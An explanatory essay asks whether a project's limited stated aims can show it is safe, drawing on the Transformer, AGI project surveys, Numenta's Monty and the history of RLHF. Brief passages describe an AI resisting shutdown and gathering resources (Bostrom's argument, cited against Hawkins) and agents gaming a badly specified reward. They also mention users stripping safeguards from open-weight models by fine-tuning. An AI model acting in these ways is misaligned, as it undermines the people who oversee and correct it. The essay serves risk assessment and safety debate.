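# Can a research project's limited aims show that it is safe, when others may use its results later?

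## Why limited aims reassure, and what they leave out

Funders, regulators and laboratories often have to judge whether a research project is safe before anyone knows what it will lead to. They usually start with what the researchers say they are trying to do now, and within what limits. A group with modest aims, such as better translations or a dataset for academics, looks far less worrying than one pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. But findings, code and trained models outlast the project, and the people who use them later may have other aims.

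Machine translation is a well-documented example. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) aimed to translate English into German and French with less computing time than earlier systems. The eight researchers, most of them at Google, trained their larger model for three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It beat the best earlier English-to-German system by more than two points on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. They also tried the design on parsing, the labelling of a sentence's grammatical structure. It is hard to see how anyone could have done serious harm with the result.

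Earlier translation networks mostly read a sentence word by word, each step waiting for the one before. The new design, the Transformer, removed the queue. For every word it computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

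Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole sentence, d is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that turns the matches into weights. Processors can do this for all the words at once, which is why training took so little time.

Nothing in the formula is specific to translation. Vaswani and colleagues knew this, and they ended their paper with plans to apply the Transformer to other tasks and to images, audio and video. They also posted their code for anyone to use. The Transformer later became the dominant design for language models, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) records.

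### The inference in steps

Written out, the reasoning from limited aims to safety is short:

1. The project attempts only X.
2. X cannot cause serious harm.
3. So the project is safe.

There is good reason to find limited aims reassuring, since early projects tend to have low capabilities (what a system is able to do, whatever anyone intends or permits). A model that can only translate sentences cannot run a cyberattack, even if its owner wants it to. Developers of advanced AI use a formal version of this reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an "inability argument" that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because tests place it below set thresholds for dangerous abilities. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper does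 not claim that it is sound. Such an argument is stronger than an appeal to aims because it rests on something testers can measure. But measuring gets harder as systems improve. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic came to base one such judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because its models had become too capable for most of the tests.

Containment helps too, because if a laboratory keeps its model on its own machines and publishes nothing, most of what can go wrong will go wrong inside the laboratory. A small project also leaves time to reassess before the next grant or the next, larger training run.

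The inference still has two gaps. One is that the description in step 1 may be false. Researchers can understate their aims, drift away from them, or write them down late. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, discuss the 2005 paper that reported the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Late in revision, the researchers added a note that put "historical curiosity" beside a new and more practical purpose, protecting public health. Even if nobody lied, a purpose stated after the experiment gives an assessor little evidence of what guided it.

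The other gap remains even when the description is true and X is harmless. Step 2 concerns what the project does, while the conclusion also covers what other people do with whatever it leaves behind. Step 3 follows only if the project has no effects beyond its aims.

### What a project leaves behind

A research output is anything a project leaves behind that others can use. Outputs differ greatly in how easily people can copy, change or withdraw them.

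| Output | Copying | Altering | Recalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Immediate for any reader | Others extend or combine them | Practically impossible; a retraction does not make readers forget |
| Methods | Easy for a skilled reader with a good description | Easy; variants soon follow | Practically impossible |
| Code | Immediate | Easy for a programmer | A host can delete its own copy, but not other people's |
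| Data | Immediate, given storage | Easy to filter, relabel or merge | As for code; models already trained on the data stay in use |
| Trained models | Immediate after release; running large ones takes costly hardware | Much cheaper than training from scratch | As for code |
| Skilled people | Slow; training takes years | They learn new things and change employers | An employer can restrict their work for a time, but cannot remove what they know |

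Even a withdrawn paper tends to stay readable, because preprint servers keep the earlier versions online. Researchers also reuse old data. For their parsing experiment, Vaswani and colleagues trained a model on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically labelled English that other researchers had described in 1993. The translation project was therefore a later use of someone else's output, meaning any use for an aim outside the original stated scope, whether by the same project or by others.

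Trained models deserve the most attention because they already have the abilities that other research results may only explain how to produce. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run and alter it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that once a developer has put weights online, nobody can withdraw all the copies. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. A developer who keeps the weights and lets people query the model over the internet can fix a fault for everyone at once. Users who have the weights can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further on harmful examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks for tests before release that include deliberately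 retraining the model for harm.

Whether a project can contain its results and take time to reassess depends on which outputs outsiders already have. Two projects with the same modest aim can differ completely in which outputs those are.

### A sum for later uses

A simple formula puts the two parts of the question side by side:

added expected harm = harm within scope + the sum, over later uses, of (probability of the use × counterfactual share × harm if it happens)

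The counterfactual share is the part of a later effect that would not have happened without this output. If three other groups were about to publish the same method, the share is small, even if someone eventually uses the method to do something terrible.

The numbers in this example are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units. A project carries an expected harm of 0.1 within its stated scope. One worrying later use has a probability of 0.2 and would cause a harm of 1,000, of which 5 per cent depends on this project's output. The later use then contributes 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10, a hundred times the harm within scope. An assessor who looked only at the stated aim would have missed nearly all of the expected harm. If the output instead adds almost nothing to what others already have, so that the share is 0.05 per cent, the later use contributes 0.2 × 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.1. That equals the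 harm within scope, and the project looks about as safe as its aims suggested.

Only one number changed between the two cases, and a description of the project's aims does not include it. That number is also hard to estimate, even for the Transformer, which is unusually well studied. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that, without the Transformer, developers would have needed a median of 7.2 times as much computation to get the same improvement, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The median is equivalent to about a fifth of all the gains from better algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years of progress.

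Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older word-by-word design, grows with scale. They trained small models of both kinds, none with more than 29 million weights. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend gives a factor of 77 at 2017 computing budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets, though the last figure is a long extrapolation from tiny models. Still, if the trend is roughly right, anyone who measured the Transformer's advantage in a small trial would have badly underestimated its value to a later developer with more computing power.

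These figures measure the method's value. They don't show how much of that value would have been lost without the paper, which depends on how soon someone else would have found the method. Vaswani and colleagues cite three rival designs that also tried to reduce step-by-step computation, and several earlier uses of attention to relate words in the same sentence, which suggests that someone else might have found it soon.

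Small shares can also mislead because they add up. Bengio and colleagues describe a test of "marginal risk" for releasing model weights, which measures how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. This is close to the counterfactual share. They warn that each release can look acceptable on this test while the total risk rises. In the invented example, a hundred projects that each add 0.1 through later uses together add 10, as much as the one project that looked alarming. An assessor who judges each project separately, against a baseline that every earlier release has already raised, will pass all hundred.

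The benefits of later use should be estimated in the same way as the harms. Bengio and colleagues point out that open weights let researchers with little money study advanced models, and let developers adapt them to minority languages or to medical note-taking. An estimate of these benefits should also account for how likely each one is and how much of it depends on the project. It would be inconsistent to dismiss a project's harms because someone else would have published the results anyway, but still give it full credit for the benefits.

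### The Collingridge dilemma

The formula requires probabilities when they are hardest to supply. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and its control, built *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) around this difficulty. He writes, in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), that society can still control a technology in its early stages, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

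Croy (1996) summarises Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee the polluted air or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now everyone can see the harms, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them as well. The early ignorance is not only due to lack of effort, because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects appear only as people build it into products, use it and scale it up. The Transformer's advantage, which grew with the size of the computer, is a small example.

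Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and correct it easily. Genus and Stirling add related advice from the same book, such as keeping several technical options open so that nobody has to rely on one. For research outputs, this favours steps that a project can reverse. For example, a laboratory can offer supervised access to a model before deciding whether to release the weights, but once it has released them, it cannot go back to supervised access alone.

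Collingridge held that people who decide about a new technology act in ignorance, without even the probabilities needed to calculate risk. If so, the second term of the formula cannot be calculated. Croy replies that Collingridge's remedy, keeping technology easy to correct, needs predictions too, because ease of correction costs money and someone who can foresee nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. Ignorance also comes in degrees. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could have said about the petrol car.

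Croy seems to have the stronger argument, at least for most research. Nobody in 2017 could have listed what people would do with the Transformer by 2026, but a reader of the paper could tell that an efficient, general method for handling sequences would be used more widely than a new set of German test sentences. That is enough to estimate a rough range, which is often all it takes to tell 10 from 0.1.

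Policymakers face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Making rules too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable.

### If everything is dual use

Nearly all research could conceivably be misused, so one objection to counting later uses is that assessors would end up condemning everything. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that scientific knowledge is commonly dual use, meaning it can be used for good or harm, and warns that broad suppression could hold back medicine, public health and defensive research. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of kitchen knives. These are used in at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible.

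The formula does not imply that making kitchen knives is wrong. Some misuse is practically certain, but one more manufacturer adds almost nothing to it, since every household already owns a knife. The harm from any single misuse, though grave for the victim, also does not spread. The result is different for a method of making a flu virus pass more easily between mammals. The chance that someone misuses it may be tiny, but there may be no other source for it, and misuse could cause a pandemic. Publication can also help defenders, and Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe built a framework for weighing that benefit against the help it gives to attackers.

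Official definitions also discount remote possibilities. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite the Fink Report, a 2004 study by the US National Research Council, which limits concern to research that "could reasonably lead to" results open to direct misuse against public health, the environment or national security. The EU's AI Act similarly refers to reasonably foreseeable misuse. Researchers on language technology disagree about how broadly to define dual use. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) contrasts a narrow definition, which covers only intentional and harmful reuse, with a broader one, and adopts the broader. A risk estimate should also use the broader definition, because a careless later use can do as much damage as a malicious one.

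Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that researchers should not be liable for everything their systems might someday do, and compare them to parents, whose responsibility for their children has limits. One can accept this and still count later use when judging whether a project is safe, because someone who misuses a published method may deserve all the blame even though publishing it made the harm more likely.

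The discounts can be abused, however. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that experts never agreed on the risks and benefits of altering flu viruses, and that people can skew such calculations towards the answer they want. American guidelines asked biologists to weigh scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage. This proved more useful to regulators and lawyers than to laboratory researchers.

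## Surveys that sorted AI projects by their declared aims

Weighing the later uses of research requires knowing who is doing it. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to identify who was doing AGI research in 2017, and again with two colleagues in 2020. These two surveys covered ethics, risk and policy, whereas earlier surveys of the field had compared technical designs. Both relied on what projects published about themselves, so readers years later can check how much the declared aims revealed.

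### How a project got onto the list

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, spread over 37 countries. Most of the apparent growth came from a wider search, which added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 had already been active in 2017, and the second survey raised the count for that year to 70. A project counted as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years, even a blog post.

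A project qualified if it said it was trying to build AGI, or if it was working on something the authors themselves regarded as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. The second criterion let in projects that never used the term, such as simulations of the brain. It did not apply to projects that used only deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples. Those qualified only if they said explicitly that they were trying to build AGI.

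The reasons for this rule were mostly practical. There were too many deep-learning projects to examine individually, and including them all would have shown little more than that many people were doing deep learning. Experts also disagreed about whether deep learning could ever lead to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that if it could, the field "would look substantially different from the picture painted in this paper".

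For each project they recorded seven attributes: the type of institution, whether its code was open, any military connections, the country, the stated goals, engagement on safety, and size. For goals they counted only explicit statements by the project or its members and ignored the context. As a result, only three of the 45 projects at for-profit companies were counted as having profit as a goal, and the authors warned that the true number might be higher.

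Engagement on safety had four possible codes:

| Code | Meaning | Projects active in 2017 | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Dedicated efforts on AGI safety | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | Acknowledges the issue, no dedicated efforts | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | Argues that the concerns are mistaken | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | Too little public information to tell | 39 | 38 |

Only 34 of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey had an identifiable position on safety. The codes do not support ranking projects from safe to dangerous, because some projects were coded "active" for doing very little. A small company called Cognitive Science & Solutions received that code for describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. OpenAI and DeepMind received the same code while running joint research on long-term safety. A project marked "unspecified" may have been doing careful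 work in private.

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that most projects were neglecting safety, but they did not estimate how likely any particular project was to cause harm. They used staff numbers as a rough measure of capability and left the question of who was closest to AGI to future research. Because the surveys described the field and did not judge whether particular projects were safe, it would be unfair to criticize them for failing to predict which ones would turn out to be dangerous.

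Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence that year, so the 2020 survey gives a rough estimate that it missed about six more. It also found 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of doing it, and suggests that some may have used the term to attract attention. A survey of declared aims can therefore miss unannounced work and include projects that do little of the work they announce.

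### Google Brain and the Transformer

Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded some of the groups they considered, including Google Brain, a machine-learning research group at Google. They knew that its researchers had collaborated with DeepMind on AGI, but most of its work was narrower, so they excluded it as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". This was reasonable under their own rule.

Three of the eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Transformer paper listed Google Brain as their affiliation. Vaswani and colleagues were working on translation, and besides their English-to-German result, they set a single-model record of 41.8 BLEU from English to French. The paper does not describe any attempt at AGI.

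Today's language models are a short step from the original Transformer, in which an encoder read the source sentence and a decoder wrote the translation. The decoder wrote one piece at a time, choosing each based on the source sentence and what it had already written. Without the encoder, the decoder can still continue whatever text it is given. If developers train it to guess the next word across an enormous amount of text, it learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these improve its guesses. People can phrase a translation, a summary or a computer program as the continuation of a prompt, so one model can attempt all of them.

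OpenAI took this approach in 2018 with its first GPT model, which had about 117 million weights and was trained on several thousand unpublished books. Google built BERT from the encoder half that same year and later used it in its search engine. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and could often do a new task when given a few examples in the prompt. Fitzgerald and colleagues began their main data collection in June 2020.

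The 2020 survey therefore included OpenAI but left out the group that had helped to invent the method OpenAI was using. It recorded links between projects, mainly shared staff, parent organisations and collaborations. But OpenAI's engineers needed none of these links to use a published method, because they only had to read the paper.

The rule partly worked, because it correctly identified an organisation that meant to use general methods to build AGI. But it would have been a mistake to treat Google Brain's absence from the list as evidence that its work posed little risk. In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, so the distinction no longer applied.

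Adding every deep-learning group would have made the survey unmanageable, as the survey said. A shorter list of published methods might have been more useful. For each method, an assessor could ask whether it works on many kinds of data, how easily others can adopt it, and whether it improves with more computing power. By the summer of 2020, the Transformer would have been near the top of the list. In 2017, when Google could still choose whether to publish it, it was much less clear whether the Transformer would improve with more computing power.

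### Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project

Numenta's profile was the opposite of Google Brain's. Jeff Hawkins led its work on software modelled on the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. The company openly aimed to build AGI and described neuroscience as "the fastest path to creating general intelligence". Fitzgerald and colleagues coded it as one of the four dismissive projects, citing Hawkins's 2015 remark, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity."

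This entry has produced only modest results so far, though its ambitious aim and dismissive attitude ought to make it one of the most worrying on the list. The work continues in the Thousand Brains Project, which began inside Numenta and became a separate non-profit in 2025. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), a white paper by the team, presents the project's first system, Monty, which is at an early stage but should "eventually implement any capabilities the human neocortex has".

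Monty learns about objects by moving a sensor over them, somewhat as a person might explore a cup with a fingertip. It consists of copies of one basic unit, the learning module. Each module stores what the sensor detected and where on the object it was. When Monty later senses an object, it compares the new readings with these stored maps, and several modules can combine their evidence to identify the object and its orientation. The team's published tests used a standard set of 77 household objects.

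The Thousand Brains Project's talk outline *Monty's Capabilities* (2025) lists fast learning, robust recognition, continual learning and low computing costs among Monty's strengths. The project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) reports a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and better models of objects made up of other objects. The team had also finished the code repository for its ultrasound work. This is respectable research on perception, but it is still very far from everything a neocortex can do.

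Hawkins argues that even a finished version would be safe. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he distinguishes the neocortex, which learns a model of the world, from the older parts of the brain, which supply drives such as hunger, fear and the wish to dominate. On his account, a machine that copied only the neocortex would lack those drives, so it would not care about surviving or gaining power unless somebody built that in.

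Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, had already published a reply to an earlier version of Hawkins's argument. He objected that the people Hawkins was answering had never assumed that AI would have human-like desires. Their argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* (2014), applies to almost any goal. A machine trying to do something, however dull, will usually do it better if nobody switches it off and it has more resources. It can therefore have reason to resist its owners even without fear or ambition.

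Muehlhauser's objection seems right, because Hawkins's argument covers only one source of danger. Leaving out the older brain removes the dangers that come from fear and ambition, which may be enough for a system that only recognises objects. But the white paper describes a system that also acts, and Monty already chooses where to move its sensor next. Bostrom's argument applies once someone gives a far more capable version a long task in the world. Hawkins's argument also leaves out the danger from a system's owners, who have drives of their own.

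That last point matters more because the team shares its work early. Its code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it, and the team publishes recordings of its research meetings well before the ideas in them work. Viviane Clay, a member of the team, defends this openness in the Thousand Brains Project's forum discussion *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*. Clay doubts that anyone can keep a powerful technology away from malicious people for long, and thinks it safer to let everyone study it and build defences. Clay also argues that early publication gives policymakers a head start and stops a few companies from controlling the technology. In any case, Clay writes, Monty "isn't anywhere near replacing someone's job".

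One participant was not persuaded, having heard the same reasoning about face recognition, deepfakes and open language models. This person thought it had mostly helped criminals and the organisations with the most resources, and that robotics could be worse because anyone can download the code but few people own a production line. Clay conceded the point about hardware. The participant agreed that the project needed no extra precautions yet, saying, "I objected to its long-term goals, not the short-term ones."

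The two agree about what Monty can do but disagree about what people will eventually do with it and whether early openness will help. Clay's best argument is that anyone can study the brain and copy its design, so someone will build such machines anyway. If so, the project makes little difference to the outcome. But an enthusiast in the same discussion praised the project for having no serious rival. If that is true, the project could make a large difference, so its supporters would have trouble relying on both claims.

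Participants in the discussion also suggested two ways to keep some influence over later use. One had run an open-source video game modification that over a hundred communities copied and altered, sometimes badly. He included corrections in updates that the communities wanted for other reasons, and most of the communities accepted them. This works only while people still want the next update. Another participant suggested publishing evidence that a model works but withholding the model until someone else builds a similar one and profits from it. Releasing the model would then make less difference to what others could do, although competitors could already use the published evidence to decide what to pursue.

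### The four largest projects of 2020

Numenta was a fairly small project in the survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed only four projects as large, meaning roughly 50 or more full-time staff: Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI.

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the first two. Blue Brain's goal was to build a detailed digital reconstruction of the mouse brain. The Human Brain Project combined brain simulation with neuroscience and medical research, with about $1 billion committed over ten years. The surveyors included both because they treated brain emulation as a type of AGI, though neither project came close to building a general intelligence. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and left EBRAINS, a shared platform of brain data and simulation tools. Blue Brain ended in 2024, and the non-profit Open Brain Institute took up its work.

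The Human Brain Project also shows that a declared limit can do little to control later use. Its European funding allowed only civil research, so the surveyors recorded that it had no military connections. But the project itself had raised the concern that armed forces could use openly published code for harmful purposes. The funding rule applied only to the project's own researchers, not to others who downloaded their work.

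DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build general AI and became two of the world's leading developers. Their declared aim distinguished them from two projects of similar size that were mainly trying to understand the brain. The aim alone would have been a poor guide, since the same list included hobby projects with less than one full-time person. It was a useful warning when an organisation also had the money and staff to pursue it.

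DeepMind and OpenAI were both coded "active" for safety, while the two brain projects were coded "unspecified". An assessor who took "active" to mean low risk would have worried least about the two organisations that went on to build the most powerful systems. Four projects are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that people who expect to build something dangerous have more reason to work on safety.

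Other declarations did not last as well as the ambition to build AGI. In 2020 OpenAI was a non-profit with a capped-profit company attached, and it released much of its work openly. It has since turned that company into a public benefit corporation, and it does not release the weights of its leading models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that once banned military applications and gradually reversed that policy. In 2020, these organisations' stated ambitions were therefore a more reliable guide to their later conduct than their promises of restraint.

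### Ratings that start with a released model

The *AI Safety Index* is one of the best-known successors to this kind of assessment. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collects evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts grade the companies from A to F. The experts judge whether a company's safety work is good enough, whereas Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded whether a project did any. OpenAI, which Fitzgerald and colleagues listed as "active" in 2020, received a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future systems, and Google DeepMind received a D.

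Comparing the nine companies in the summer 2026 edition with the 2020 survey gives another check on the older list:

| Company | Position in the 2020 survey | Overall grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not yet exist | C+ |
| OpenAI | Listed, active on safety | C |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind listed, active on safety; Google Brain excluded | C |
| Meta | Listed for Facebook's CommAI project, moderate on safety | D+ |
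| Z.ai | Existed, but not listed | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Surveyors searched Alibaba and found no AGI project | D- |
| xAI | Did not yet exist | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not yet exist | F |
| Mistral | Did not yet exist | F |

Only three of the nine had an entry in 2020. Alibaba most clearly shows how a declared aim, or the lack of one, can mislead, because the surveyors looked carefully and found nothing. For four others there was nothing to find, though some of their founders came from projects on the list. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mistral's came from DeepMind and Meta. Research projects also produce skilled people, and a survey of projects cannot show where those people will go next.

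The Index can also miss projects at an early stage. The Future of Life Institute mainly selects companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that once did and are still investing in new ones. It also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It judged capability using a public leaderboard from April 2026, and a laboratory that has released nothing cannot appear on a leaderboard, however ambitious it is. Safe Superintelligence, for example, is not among the nine companies, although it announced at its founding in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. The Thousand Brains Project is not included either.

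The Institute made an exception to its rule for DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. It kept the company for one more edition because of DeepSeek's sustained investment in research towards superintelligence. A company's research direction could therefore keep it in the Index if it was already included, but there is no similar provision for newcomers.

Related ratings have a similar limitation. SaferAI, a non-profit, ranks the safety frameworks that companies have published. AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, covers leading AI companies, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index examines how transparent developers are about their models. These raters have little to assess at a young laboratory with no model and no published framework.

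Raters have good reason to begin with released models, because they can test them, and the Future of Life Institute warns that company leaders' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". A laboratory with no product may have little to offer besides such commitments. Raters could still apply several of the Index's indicators to it, including whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, how it protects whistleblowers, and how it monitors models that only its own staff use. They would depend heavily on the laboratory's cooperation, but they already have that problem with established companies, since four of the nine did not return the Institute's 2026 questionnaire.

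## Learning from human feedback, a safety method that became a product method

A project that aims to make AI safer sounds even more reassuring than one with modest aims. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, came from safety research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried it on simulated robots and video games in 2017. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public. AI safety researchers have since disagreed about whether the method did more to make AI safe or to speed up its development.

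### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that chooses and takes actions, by giving it a numerical reward that it learns to increase. This suits video games, which keep score. It is much harder to write a good score for scrambling an egg, and an agent may find a way to earn a badly written one without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second network, the reward model, to work out the score from people's choices. Three processes run at the same time:

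1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model learns from all the choices so far.

The reward model predicts a reward for each step in a clip and adds these up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

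P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work in a similar way, using the gap between two players' scores to predict who will win.

People needed to judge less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on about 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the agent matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers also taught a simulated robot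 to do backflips, for which no score existed, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

One failure was useful for safety. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

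The paper gave two reasons for the work. If people could communicate their real objectives to machines, that would help with the worry that AI might pursue the wrong ones. Doing so would also "greatly expand the possible impact" of reinforcement learning, which had succeeded mostly on tasks with a clear score. Anyone who read the introduction in 2017 could have seen that the method was meant to be useful as well as safe.

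Paul Christiano, who led the work, later wrote that he had intended to move on from robots and games to language models by 2018. An early attempt in 2017 used an older design than the Transformer and did not look promising enough to scale up.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI's alignment team worked on making AI systems do what people intend. It applied the method to GPT-3, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the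 reward model scored highly. The team called the result InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was better at doing what people asked, which was what the contractors were judging, but it was not necessarily more capable overall. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. That figure fell to 71 per cent when the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt.

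The reinforcement-learning stage for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, a safety team, made a good business case for this extra training. They concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

The training also improved safety. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when the researchers asked it to be respectful. But because it was better at following instructions, including bad ones, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when they explicitly asked for it.

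OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, using similar training adapted to conversation. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In a statement on its AGI plans, OpenAI presented the move from GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as progress towards "increasingly aligned and steerable models". OpenAI also said that discussing safety and capabilities separately was a false dichotomy. InstructGPT supports that claim, but the claim also makes it harder for outsiders to know what a company means when it says it is working on safety.

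### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that researchers needed to try the basic solution before they could make much progress on the cases where it would fail, such as tasks too difficult for people to judge. Several more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge.

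As for speeding up AI, Christiano thought RLHF had mattered little commercially so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought other developers would increasingly have had reason to use RLHF anyway. He considered it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will resent taxes more.

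A critic who replied to the essay found this hard to believe. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free conversational assistant that anyone could use, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues.

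The two were partly arguing about different totals. The critic counted all AI spending, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. On Christiano's view, RLHF's contribution would be close to zero.

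So most of the disagreement is about the counterfactual share. Two kinds of evidence could narrow it down.

The first is a fair comparison between RLHF and imitation. Ouyang and colleagues provide part of one by comparing InstructGPT with a large model trained only on the contractors' example answers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73 per cent of the time, which seems a bigger advantage than "nearly as well" suggests. But this measures what the contractors liked, and nobody knows how many of ChatGPT's users would have stayed away if it had been somewhat worse.

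The critic and Christiano also discussed two later comparisons, both flawed. In 2022 OpenAI offered one GPT-3.5 model trained by imitation and another trained with RLHF. Christiano saw only modest differences between them, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies, which the critic took as a sign that a chatbot trained without RLHF was not a viable product. His evidence that Microsoft had not used RLHF was another commenter's guess, and Christiano thought the chatbot was simply badly trained, since it repeated itself more than earlier models trained without RLHF.

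The Bing case shows a weakness in the InstructGPT figures, though. A company may care more about the rare answer that ends up in the newspapers than about the average one, and preference tests on ordinary requests provide little evidence about rare answers. A better experiment would start with one base model, finish training a copy with each method using the same amount of human labour, and let large numbers of people use both versions and try to provoke bad answers.

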